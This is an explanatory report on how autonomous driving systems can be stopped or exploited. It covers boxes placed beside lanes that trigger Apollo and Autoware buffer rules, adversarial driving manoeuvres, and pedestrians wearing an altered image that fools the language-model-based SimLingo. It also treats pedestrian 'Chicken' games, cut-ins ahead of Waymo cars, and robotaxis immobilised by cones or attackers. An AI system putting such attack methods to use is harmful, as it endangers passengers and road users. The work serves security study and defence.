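The team ran the complete driving system, including perception and control, in a simulator more than ten times for each of three faults. In the Autoware test, the car stopped about 10 m before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The team confirmed from the code that it would never have moved off.

The team tested only this Autoware fault with a real vehicle. They marked out a lane 3.5 m wide in a car park and put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it. For safety, a person drove the car, a Lincoln fitted with a laser scanner. The team then replayed the recorded data through Autoware, which detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The test shows that real sensor data can trigger the fault, but Autoware did not stop an actual car. A UC Irvine press release (2022) describes the test less precisely, as a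 course set up "to test the reactions of driverless cars".

### The Apollo lane check

Apollo's check for a blocked lane starts with the distance between the lane's two edges. It adds a buffer of 0.4 m to each stationary object, on the side facing the car. If the buffer extends into the lane, the usable space shrinks accordingly. Apollo then compares what is left with the width of the car, 2.11 m by default. With an object touching each edge of a lane of width w, it treats the lane as blocked when

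w − 2 × 0.4 < 2.11, or w < 2.91 m.

Wan and colleagues give the example of a lane 2.7 m wide, the minimum they cite for urban areas. The lane is empty, but the buffers leave only 1.9 m, 21 cm too little for the car. On a single-lane road, the car stops permanently.

By the same arithmetic, one object leaves 2.3 m of a 2.7 m lane, so the car can pass. Two objects block that lane only if they stand, on average, within about 10 cm of its edges, because the buffer around an object farther out takes up less of the lane. Two objects would not block a 3 m lane. Autoware has a much larger buffer of 1.2 m, and the team calculates that its fault affects lanes up to 4.35 m wide. In a 2.7 m lane, Autoware can stop even when the boxes are more than 80 cm outside the edges.

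Removing the buffer would let the car through, but Apollo would then accept any gap as wide as the car, with no allowance for a small error in steering or in an object's measured position. This would apply to objects inside the lane as well as beside it. The buffer is a safety constraint, and in this case the car cannot keep it and still make progress. Even if the car were centred between two boxes at the edges of a 2.7 m lane, it would pass each at just under 30 cm, less than the required 40 cm.

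Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margin to the circumstances, for example by reducing it at low speed, when a car needs less room. If Apollo used a hypothetical 25 cm at walking pace, the lane would have 2.2 m of usable space and the car could get through slowly. An attacker could still slow the car down but could no longer stop it with objects outside the lane. The team left designing such a margin to future work because it would also have to account for vehicle size and road conditions.

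Their other suggestion, detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, seems less promising. Qi Alfred Chen, a team member, said in the university's press release that vehicles cannot tell whether objects were left deliberately or by accident. Even a car that could recognise a trap would still have to decide whether the gap was wide enough. Detection might be more useful for alerting a remote operator. Of the nine faults, only the one with the off-road box and the oncoming lane looks like a programming error that a patch could fix. The other eight come from cautious settings or logic that someone probably chose for a reason.

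### Manoeuvres that cause collisions

An opponent may also find situations in which a car is not cautious enough. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) presents Acero, which searches for ways to drive near a driverless car that make it leave its lane or hit something. The attacking car must not crash, and it has to obey traffic signals, keep to the correct side of the road, maintain safe distances and avoid extreme steering or braking. These rules cover only part of traffic law, so a manoeuvre that looks innocent may still be illegal.

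Song and colleagues ran 7,000 simulated tests and found 341 safety violations, 73% of which ended in a collision with another vehicle, a person or an object. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that relies on an attentive human, had 219 violations in 2,000 tests (11%), and Autoware had 122 in 5,000 (2.4%). Each test was a search lasting several minutes, in which Acero could rewind the simulation and try a different move, so a driver on a real road would succeed less often. When the team replayed a sample of the attacks with random errors of up to 5% in steering, throttle and braking, only about a quarter still worked, whereas placing boxes at the roadside doesn't require such precision.

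The causes differ from those PlanFuzz found. Song and colleagues sorted the attacks into 28 groups. In 13 of them the attacker blocked the victim's view, and in 10 the victim misidentified, lost track of or mispredicted something. In one attack, the car ahead of openpilot braked, then sped up and turned right. With its view of the bend blocked for about a second, openpilot drove straight on into a wall.

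Only five groups came from the planner. In one of them, Autoware failed to react when the car in front braked hard, because a setting had switched off part of its braking logic. Changing that setting prevented the crash. Wan and colleagues had tested the same release, Autoware 1.14.0, and found that it stopped for boxes well outside the lane. The same software was too cautious in one situation and not cautious enough in another, so making it more or less cautious overall would have fixed one fault and worsened the other.

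### Pedestrians dressed as a stop sign

In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) also made a simulated car stop without good reason, but by fooling its perception. Two pedestrians each wore half of a picture of a red flower, which the team had altered to make image-recognition software classify it as a stop sign. The pedestrians walked along the pavement at about the car's speed to stay in view. The car ran SimLingo, a learned driving system that uses a language model to interpret camera images.

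SimLingo came to a full stop in five of ten runs. It never stopped when the pedestrians stood still or when one pedestrian wore the whole picture. It stopped in one run of ten when two walking pedestrians wore plain clothes, and in three with an unaltered picture of the flower. With so few runs, chance could explain the difference between five and one (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14). The evidence that walking matters is somewhat stronger (five stops against none, p ≈ 0.03).

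This is not semantic denial of service as Wan and colleagues define it. Stopping would have been correct if the sign had been real, so the remedy is better perception, perhaps with a map of known signs as a check. Better perception would not help with the boxes, which Autoware had already detected correctly. The stops were also temporary, because a car that stops for a sign may drive on once the junction is clear.

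### Whether later planners have the same faults

A later version of Apollo still had closely related faults. *Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested Apollo 7.0 with perfect perception by adding cones and vehicles that left the best path usable. In one case, two obstacles near a junction exit made the car treat a 3.5 m wide lane as impassable and take a worse path through the next lane. The 0.4 m buffer cannot fully explain this, because buffers around objects at both edges of the lane would still leave 2.7 m. In a set of searches across six driving tasks, the program found an average of 64 poor decisions, of which the team unanimously confirmed 39. More than half of the poor decisions were caused by misjudging the effect of obstacles or the space between them. However, the program discarded runs in which the car failed to complete its task, so the study does not show whether Apollo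 7.0 could still stop permanently.

In 2022, Wan and colleagues left out learned planners, which they described as experimental. Researchers have since developed many, but there appears to be no public test of a learned planner against planning invariants. The closest is Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz's *PlanT 2.0* (2025), which examines a planner trained to imitate a rule-based one. The planner receives the exact positions of nearby objects, so perception plays no part. When the team moved a set of roadworks from the lane to the side of the road, the planner still steered around it. When they left the roadworks in the lane but removed the cones behind the warning sign, it did not react. The planner had apparently learned to associate cones with swerving, but not to check whether they blocked its path. Swerving around the roadside roadworks was a needless reaction to a harmless object, but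 the team looked at changes of path and did not report whether the car could be made to stop.

Other recent work mostly measures unsafe driving. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, made learned planners choose unsafe paths, with collision rates of up to 50%. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), hostile traffic made two learned planners fail more often, almost always through collisions that were the planners' fault. Neither study set out to find needless stops. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) lists stalling, with no adversary involved, as one of three practically important failures of learned planners.

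Learning may reduce some kinds of excessive caution. *SAH-Drive* (2025) describes a system that normally uses a conservative rule-based planner but switches to a learned one to get past an illegally parked car. But according to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), the strongest recent planners on nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, still combine learning with rule-based selection or refinement. If those rules include a fixed margin, the Apollo problem could return however well the learned part drives.

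A direct test looks feasible because PlanT 2.0 takes a list of objects as its input, so researchers could add boxes beside the lane and record whether the car keeps going. Wan and colleagues also expected that PlanFuzz could guide its search with a learned planner's gradients, which show how small input changes affect the output, instead of measurements from the code. Commercial planners are harder for outsiders to examine because companies rarely publish them.

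## Pedestrians and drivers who take priority from yielding cars

A pedestrian can stop a driverless car by stepping in front of it, even if the car's planner has none of these faults. The car is right to stop, but people who learn that it always stops have no reason to wait for it, so on a busy street it may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, a name that Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, credit to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. Pedestrians can cause the same paralysis as a deliberate blockade, although they usually only want to cross the road.

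How bad it gets depends on the crowd. Suppose people reach a crossing at random, none of them ever waits, and the car needs a gap of T = 4 seconds to get through. If λ people arrive per second, the car's average wait is

(e^(λT) − λT − 1)/λ.

A car that always yields to pedestrians would wait about 1 second if one person crossed every ten seconds, 50 seconds if one crossed every second, and 25 minutes if two crossed every second. Always yielding would barely delay the car in a quiet suburb, but it would make a busy shopping street practically impassable.

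### Why people would stop waiting

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse who gives way at crossings. Its starting point, as summarised in TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*, is that in most cities a "tiny risk of injury or death" makes pedestrians cautious, which keeps traffic flowing. The risk exists because a human driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. According to Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a driverless car is none of these, so people can cross wherever they like if it can detect them and brake in time.

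Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome calmly crossing through traffic that makes tourists hesitate, because the residents know how the drivers behave. Pedestrians would learn the behavior of an autonomous car that always stops much more easily than that of Roman drivers.

Camara and Fox make the braking condition exact. If a car is too close, it will hit a pedestrian who steps out, whatever either of them does. If it is far enough away, the pedestrian can get across even if it never slows down. Between these distances lies a "trust zone", where the pedestrian is safe only if the car brakes. The boundaries are

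d_crash = vt + v²/(2μg) and d_escape = vw/s,

where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time, μ the grip of its tyres, g the acceleration due to gravity, w the car's width and s the pedestrian's walking speed.

For a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, the trust zone runs from 4.3 m to 7.1 m in front of a 2 m wide car that is travelling at 5 m/s, with a half-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.7. A pedestrian who steps out 6 m in front of a human driver is gambling that the driver will brake, but stepping out at that distance is safe if the car always brakes. At 50 km/h the zone disappears, because the car needs 21 m to stop and a pedestrian can already clear its path when the car is 20 m away. Taking priority from a yielding car is therefore mainly a low-speed problem.

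In HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball says the model is "certainly not a prediction", since several outcomes are possible. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that he had not yet tried stepping in front of a driverless car himself.

Other evidence supports this, but most of it is indirect. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people said they would be more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than human-driven ones. Camara and Fox (2020) cite trials of driverless minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala as examples of the drawback of perfectly safe vehicles.

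### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car at an unmarked crossing face a similar choice. Suppose that whoever waits while the other goes loses 2 seconds, that each loses 1 second if both hesitate, and that a crash is as bad for each as losing 100 seconds.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | Each loses 1 s | Pedestrian loses 2 s, car loses nothing |
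| Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian loses nothing, car loses 2 s | Each loses 100 s |

Let q be the probability that the car goes. On average, going costs the pedestrian 100q seconds, while yielding costs 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. These are equal when q = 1/99, so the pedestrian should always yield if q is higher and always go if it is lower. The same calculation applies to the car. When each side goes with probability 1/99, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Both sides then go in about one encounter in 9,800 (99²), and each loses 1.01 seconds on average.

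The game has two other equilibria, in which one side always goes and the other always yields. If everyone knows the car will yield, the result is the equilibrium in which the pedestrian always goes, because the pedestrian loses no time by going but loses 1 second by hesitating. The car loses 2 seconds every time.

That is twice what the car loses in the mixed equilibrium, but the two sides together lose slightly less (2.00 seconds instead of 2.02) and nobody crashes. Always yielding is therefore better overall in a single encounter. The objections to it concern who bears the delay and what happens when pedestrians keep coming.

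A crash penalty of 100 seconds is far too low for a collision with a car. If the penalty is C seconds, and C is more than 2, each side goes with probability 1/(C − 1).

| Cost to each side if both go | Probability that each side goes | How often both go | Average loss for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1/2 | Once in 4 encounters | 1.50 s |
| 100 s | 1/99 | Once in about 9,800 | 1.01 s |
| 1,000,000 s | About one in a million | Once in about a trillion | 1.00 s |

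At a million seconds, a fleet that makes this threat in a billion such encounters a year would expect one crash in a thousand years, and its cars would lose half as much time as cars that always yield. But this assumes that pedestrians hold back too. If they treat a one-in-a-million risk as zero and always go, a crash happens every time the car goes, and the same fleet has a thousand crashes a year. Pedestrians could easily make this mistake because they are unlikely to learn such a small risk from experience.

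### Chicken in small steps

In the worked example with C = 100, both sides hesitate in 98% of encounters, and the game ends before either has crossed. In real encounters, each side keeps watching the other and adjusting. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore models the two sides' approach to each other as a series of small games, now called Sequential Chicken.

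The model divides each side's path into squares. On every turn the car and the pedestrian choose at the same moment to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Let y and x be the number of squares that the car and the pedestrian have left before their paths cross, and let t be the number of the turn. The value of a position to the two sides is

v(y, x, t) = V[ v(y − a, x − b, t + 1) ], with a and b each equal to 1 or 2.

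Here a is the number of squares the car moves on that turn, and b is the number the pedestrian moves. Four positions can follow: both slow, only the pedestrian fast, only the car fast, and both fast. Their values form a two-by-two game like the one above, and V is the result each side can expect at that game's equilibrium. Each value depends on positions closer to the crossing point, so a computer can start from the end, where the outcome is known, and work backwards. A crash occurs if both sides are within one square of the crossing point at the same time.

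If both sides are two squares away, they crash whatever they do. At three squares, they avoid a crash only if one goes fast and the other slow, so each does best to choose almost at random, and they crash about half the time. If we ignore the small penalty for delay, the chance of a crash is one in three from four squares away, one in five from five, and one in eight from six. Farther out, delay matters more than the remote risk of a crash, so each side is less likely to slow down.

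Once one side slows and the other does not, the faster one goes first. This usually happens early, but there is always some chance that neither yields in time. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both sides includes a non-zero chance of a collision.

The basic model also assumes that a crash is equally bad for both sides. Camara and Fox report that when it is worse for one side, that side yields more often, which would favour the car. The single game above gives the opposite result in its mixed equilibrium, so theory alone does not settle who gives way. If a crash is as bad as losing a million seconds for the pedestrian and 100 seconds for the car, the car goes about once in a million encounters and the pedestrian once in 99, because each side's probability of going has to make the other indifferent between going and yielding.

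### A trial with a real vehicle

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the Sequential Chicken model on 27 volunteers, who each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. When the vehicle and the pedestrian were due to reach the same spot at about the same time, the software used the model to choose between full and half speed every half second. It treated a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

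For safety, the vehicle could not exceed 0.2 m/s, about a seventh of normal walking speed. The volunteers had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a factor of about 3.5. A passenger held down a switch and could stop the vehicle by letting go. The switch was essential because the team had hidden pedestrians from the vehicle's obstacle map, and the usual automatic safety systems rely on detecting obstacles.

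The recordings contained 572 conflict states, moments when the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. The pedestrian went first in 57% of them and the vehicle in 43%. These figures are weak evidence of who would win on a real street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and farther back after the pedestrian lost. This produced many conflicts but also pushed the results towards an even split.

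Almost no pedestrians had yielded at 4 m, but nearly all had by the time they were close to the crossing point, much as the model predicts. The model fitted less well in the last metre, where it predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time, but almost everyone did. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have frozen in surprise because the vehicle was so close.

The model fitted best when it treated a crash as only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Nobody would accept being hit by a car to save 3 seconds, so the figure must have another explanation. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and the volunteers knew someone would stop it. The model also counts a crash whenever the volunteer and the vehicle are in the same square, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of a near miss.

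Earlier experiments support the view that the setting matters. According to Camara and Fox, pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory also behaved as if a collision were as bad as a delay of about 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit them, people behaved as if a collision were worse than almost any delay.

The passenger made three emergency stops. Afterwards, the pedestrians involved all said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without this protection. The software did not always yield, but they had found a part of the system that did. This is a small but direct example of people exploiting a safety measure they know about.

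The trial had no comparison with a vehicle that always yields, so it did not measure how much progress a vehicle gains from the threat. Both sides also had to move in straight lines, whereas a pedestrian on a street can walk around a slow vehicle. The trial is good evidence that people time their yielding roughly as Sequential Chicken predicts, at least at very low speed, but it does not show whether they would keep yielding to a car they met every day.

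### Shorter gaps in front of a Waymo car

Drivers can also take priority from a cautious car. In one junction scenario in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026), drivers accelerated early when the automated car yielded, but gave way when it did not.

The largest comparison from real roads concerns drivers who cut in. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched recordings made by cars from the robotaxi company Waymo and measured the bumper-to-bumper gap between the entering car and the one behind it at the start of the cut-in.

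| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of human-driven cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the entering car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The median gap was 1.99 m shorter ahead of the Waymo car. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although it is small compared with the variation between cut-ins. Differences in traffic speed do not fully explain it, because among cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was still shorter ahead of the Waymo car, at 7.51 m compared with 9.25 m.

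One explanation is that drivers exploit the Waymo car: they know it will not accelerate to close the gap, so they take gaps they would not risk in front of a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest that drivers may be correctly judging that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, which makes a shorter gap less dangerous. In that case, taking the shorter gap is no more reckless than following more closely on a dry road than on a wet one.

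Alhuraish and colleagues describe the larger speed difference as a higher closing speed and therefore take it as a sign of exploitation. But in 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, the entering car was moving at least as fast, so the gap was not closing at that moment. At the median speed advantage of 6.9 km/h, the gap grows by 2 m in about a second, which is the whole difference between the median gaps, so a driver who is pulling away can reasonably accept a smaller one.

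The lower share of gaps under 5 m also fits poorly with exploitation. Drivers confident that the car would always brake should have taken more of the shortest gaps, unless the Waymo car's longer following distance made such gaps rare. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that this following distance may have affected the gaps drivers accepted, and that they cannot separate its effect from the drivers' intentions with their data.

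The distances should be treated with some caution. The results table gives a median smallest separation of 12.10 m during cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, which is larger than the median gap at the start. That is impossible if both distances are measured from bumper to bumper, as the paper states, so at least one was probably measured another way.

Research on car-following has had the same difficulty. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* found that people left shorter average time gaps behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined explanations for such findings other than a change in how people drive.

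In the simulator study *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers spent less time on average at short gaps when more of the trucks were automated. That average could be misleading, because drivers had not changed how closely they followed cars or trucks. They spent more time behind trucks, where they always left more room.

On balance, the Waymo data fit sensible driving at least as well as deliberate exploitation. Waymo first released the dataset in 2021, when few drivers had much experience with driverless cars, so the gaps may have changed since.

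The right remedy depends on why drivers cut in. Making the car's reactions less predictable might discourage drivers who are exploiting it, but drivers who rely on its brakes could no longer count on it to brake, which could cause crashes. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners add at least 2 m of buffer, which would make each cut-in safer but leave more room for the next one.

### Should a car ever refuse to yield?

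In 2018 the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales asked the public whether a driverless car should ever "edge through" pedestrians, which might injure someone who did not move. Human drivers with right of way sometimes edge through. The commissions noted that this would be unacceptable if the pedestrians had gathered around a casualty lying in the road, and that software might not recognise such a situation.

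According to the Scottish Law Commission's account of the responses (2019), about 60 of the 125 people and organisations that addressed the question were strongly opposed, and about 30 were in favour, mostly with restrictions. Charles Fox, one of the researchers behind Sequential Chicken, made the strongest case in favour. He argued that a car must be able to hit pedestrians, or penalise them in some other way, because otherwise they will take priority every time. He wrote that the car would carry out the threat extremely rarely, but that the system must include some small probability of doing so.

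Wayve, a developer of self-driving software, said edging through would probably be necessary in most city centres. FiveAI, another developer, thought people who refuse to move could reasonably expect some risk, as they would with a human driver, but stressed that speeds would be low. Other supporters wanted to exclude pedestrians who were standing still, or to allow edging forward but not contact.

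Many opponents rejected the idea outright. Groups representing disabled people pointed out that someone who is blind, deaf or unable to move quickly may not notice the car or be able to get out of its way. The threat would then put the people least able to avoid the car at risk without speeding up the car.

Others objected to putting the car's progress first. John Parkin, a professor who responded, wrote that autonomous vehicles in cities "should be subservient to the needs of people". People who share that view may like Millard-Ball's prospect of streets where pedestrians come first. If a car can't get down a crowded street, they would send it another way.

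Programming a threat also differs legally from a driver's misjudgement. Camara and Fox warn that a court might regard a death caused by a deliberate programming choice as premeditated. They call provoking occasional crashes "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution" and propose that the car instead sometimes come close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable, without touching them. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who held that a person's intimate space extends to 0.45 m and their personal space to 1.2 m.

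Sequential Chicken still works with a smaller penalty, but the car has to impose it more often. In the worked game, a penalty of 3 seconds means that both sides go in a quarter of encounters. The minimum penalty is the 2 seconds lost by waiting. If the discomfort is equivalent to less than that, pedestrians do better to go every time, and the car causes discomfort without deterring them. The trial's fitted value of 3 seconds is consistent with a penalty just above that minimum, but the trial cannot separate discomfort from the fear of a collision.

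A close approach also has to be safe. With the reaction time and grip assumed earlier, a car can stop within 1.2 m only if it is travelling below about 1.9 m/s (7 km/h). This limits the method to roughly walking pace, and a safety filter that kept the car 2 m from people would rule it out. A car feels no discomfort, so its designers would have to decide how much a pedestrian's discomfort should count. Even if nobody is hurt, they would be deliberately making members of the public uncomfortable, and Camara and Fox describe the legal position as unclear.

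Several respondents to the consultation preferred audible warnings, and some suggested spraying water. Many wanted the car to hand control to a human in these situations, which is not possible in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

A car could also bluff by signalling that it will go first, then yielding if the pedestrian or other driver does not. Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, modelled encounters between a driverless car with an external display and a human driver who wants to turn left across its path. Deception improved safety in 40 of 484 cases (8.3%), and an experiment in a virtual-reality driving simulator supported the result. But when participants had little trust in the display, using it made the encounters less efficient. Pedestrians who repeatedly saw cars signal that they would go first and then stop would probably learn to ignore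 the display.

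## Robotaxis immobilised on city streets

A taxi driver who is blocked by someone in the road can sound the horn, argue, reverse or drive round them. A robotaxi has no driver, so once it stops it often stays put until someone outside the car changes the situation. Protesters have used this to make a political point, and attackers have used it, knowingly or not, to keep passengers within reach.

### How a driverless car stops and starts again

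How long a robotaxi stands still depends on why it stopped. If a person is close to it, it waits for them to move, as it would at a crossing. If its software cannot interpret the road ahead, the car may send a question to the company's remote staff and wait for an answer. If it cannot continue the trip, it starts its fallback procedure.

In standards for automated driving, that fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US senator Edward Markey that a lorry would, for example, pull safely off the freeway if remote staff failed to answer its request. Markey put the same questions to six other companies, and several gave similar answers, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

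Stopping fits this definition well because a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over. But the definition is about crashes, so it does not cover a passenger with an attacker at the window or a bus stuck behind the car.

Remote staff can help, but most of them cannot drive the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. They do not watch particular cars. They answer questions or suggest paths, and the car's software can reject their suggestions. Specially trained staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), but only to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. Waymo said in February 2026 that staff had never done this outside training.

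According to Tesla's letter to Markey, its remote staff can take direct control of a stopped car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The higher speed could help a car get away from an attacker. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s could easily keep up with a car moving at 2 mph (0.9 m/s), but 10 mph (4.5 m/s) is faster than most people jog. However, Tesla's software has to grant control first, and the letter does not specify whether it would do so while someone is touching the car.

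Giving remote staff more power is also risky, because they make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

When advice is not enough, someone has to come and move the car. During a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car. With the company's help, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive to a parking garage. The whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Passengers cannot do this because the software does not let them take over from the driver's seat.

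### Traffic cones on bonnets

In the summer of 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, stopped robotaxis dozens of times by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how one car's side lights flashed orange once the cone was in place, and the car then stood still.

A Mission Local (2023) reporter went out with four of the protesters on 8 July. The protesters stopped three cars before giving up at 11 p.m. On their best night that week they had stopped about ten, and they sometimes caught the same car more than once. KQED reports that Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at any given time and Cruise had 300 at night, so ten stops affected at most about one car in 40.

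The protesters spent almost nothing, since they rode bicycles and used abandoned cones, but they acknowledged that the protest was legally "more edgy" than their earlier stunts. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. The protesters said that a company crew could arrive within ten minutes, which was probably the best case. Placing a cone took a few seconds, but the company had to send a crew, and the car could block a street for ten minutes or more.

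It is not clear which rule the cone triggered, though the protesters did not need to know this to stop the cars. Mission Local wrote that the cars treated cones as signs of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson rejected the protesters' understanding of how the cars work. Neither company answered when KQED asked why a cone disabled the cars. The software may have stopped them simply because something was on the bonnet. Ziwen Wan, one of the researchers who tested boxes beside the road, blamed overly conservative programming in general, but he had not studied either company's software.

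The protesters also limited the harm themselves by avoiding bus stops and the middle of junctions and by trying to leave cars with passengers alone, though they once approached a Waymo with dark windows and a woman inside swore at them. Someone who wanted to cause more disruption would not have followed these rules. The protest did not achieve its immediate aim, because California's regulator voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

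### Fifty bookings for one dead-end street

In July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer, gathered 50 people near a long dead-end street in San Francisco at dusk. They all ordered Waymos at the same time and did not get in. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street In Prankster's DDOS Attack* (2025) reports that each person paid a $5 no-show charge, or $250 in total.

The prank did not exploit a safety constraint. Like the visitor's errand for the hospital robot, it relied on legitimate requests.

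Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) describes how cars gathered in the street and Waymo then disabled rides until the next morning. Bedigan (2025) reports that the shutdown covered only the immediate area. Most of the lost service therefore probably came from Waymo's response rather than from the time the cars spent in the street. Waymo could limit how many cars it sends to one street, but this would leave people waiting after a concert or football match.

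### Passengers stuck while people attack the car

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when a man crossed in front of it, doubled back and began punching the windows. He tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says the passengers called Waymo's support line. Staff told them that Waymo would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked.

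The attack lasted about six minutes. Bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off when he moved far enough away. The police arrived shortly afterwards.

In a similar attack on 9 May 2026, two men approached Sherman Watson's Waymo while it was stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), the car stayed still after one of them grabbed the bumper, and remote staff declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed its windows and climbed on it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson had no way to sound the horn. Neither account records why the men left.

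In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on electric bicycles surrounded the Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author. They banged on the windows and demanded that he open up, but gave up and rode away after about five minutes.

In all three cases the car stayed put because people were close to it. An attacker who triggers this rule risks only arrest, and that risk may be small. According to Barmann, the police recorded the attack on Watson's car only as "malicious mischief". Some attackers may not have known about the rule. Fulop's attacker seemed carried away by anger and would probably have attacked the car whatever its software did, but because of the rule he had six minutes to do it.

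The same response leaves empty cars exposed to attack. Hoodline (2026) describes how people in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded an unoccupied Waymo in February 2024, smashed its windows and threw a lit firework inside. Fortune's *Waymo robotaxi destroyed by crowd* (2024) notes that it was unclear whether they acted out of malice towards robotaxis or a celebration had got out of hand.

A passenger is sometimes no worse off if the car stays still. Sorman-Nilsson said that he felt safe behind locked doors with the car's cameras recording, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The locked car was enough protection for him because the men only banged on the glass. It protected Watson much less once his windscreen had shattered, and Fulop thought his attacker would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window.

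Driving off would have protected Watson but might have run over the man holding the bumper. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asks whether a robotaxi may endanger attackers to protect its occupants, and whether legal standards for human self-defence could apply to a machine. A human driver can judge such a case on the spot, but a company has to decide in advance for thousands of cars. People could also exploit a rule that let cars drive off under attack, for instance by reporting a false attack to get a car through a crowd.

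### Why many cars stop together

A cone stops one car, but a situation that triggers the same rule throughout a fleet can stop hundreds. So far, these fleet-wide stops seem to have happened only by accident.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) explained to the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. This worked for several hours, but from about 5 p.m. requests far exceeded their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

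Such a system can cope for hours and then fail when too many cars need help. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute, and every car reaches another dark junction after a minute's driving. With 200 cars in the area, about 133 requests arrive each minute and the cars hardly queue. With 800 cars, each gets an answer only once every 5.7 minutes and spends more than four of those minutes in the queue.

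The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and had 1,593 such stops. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so staff or emergency workers had to move the car in fewer than 64 cases. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

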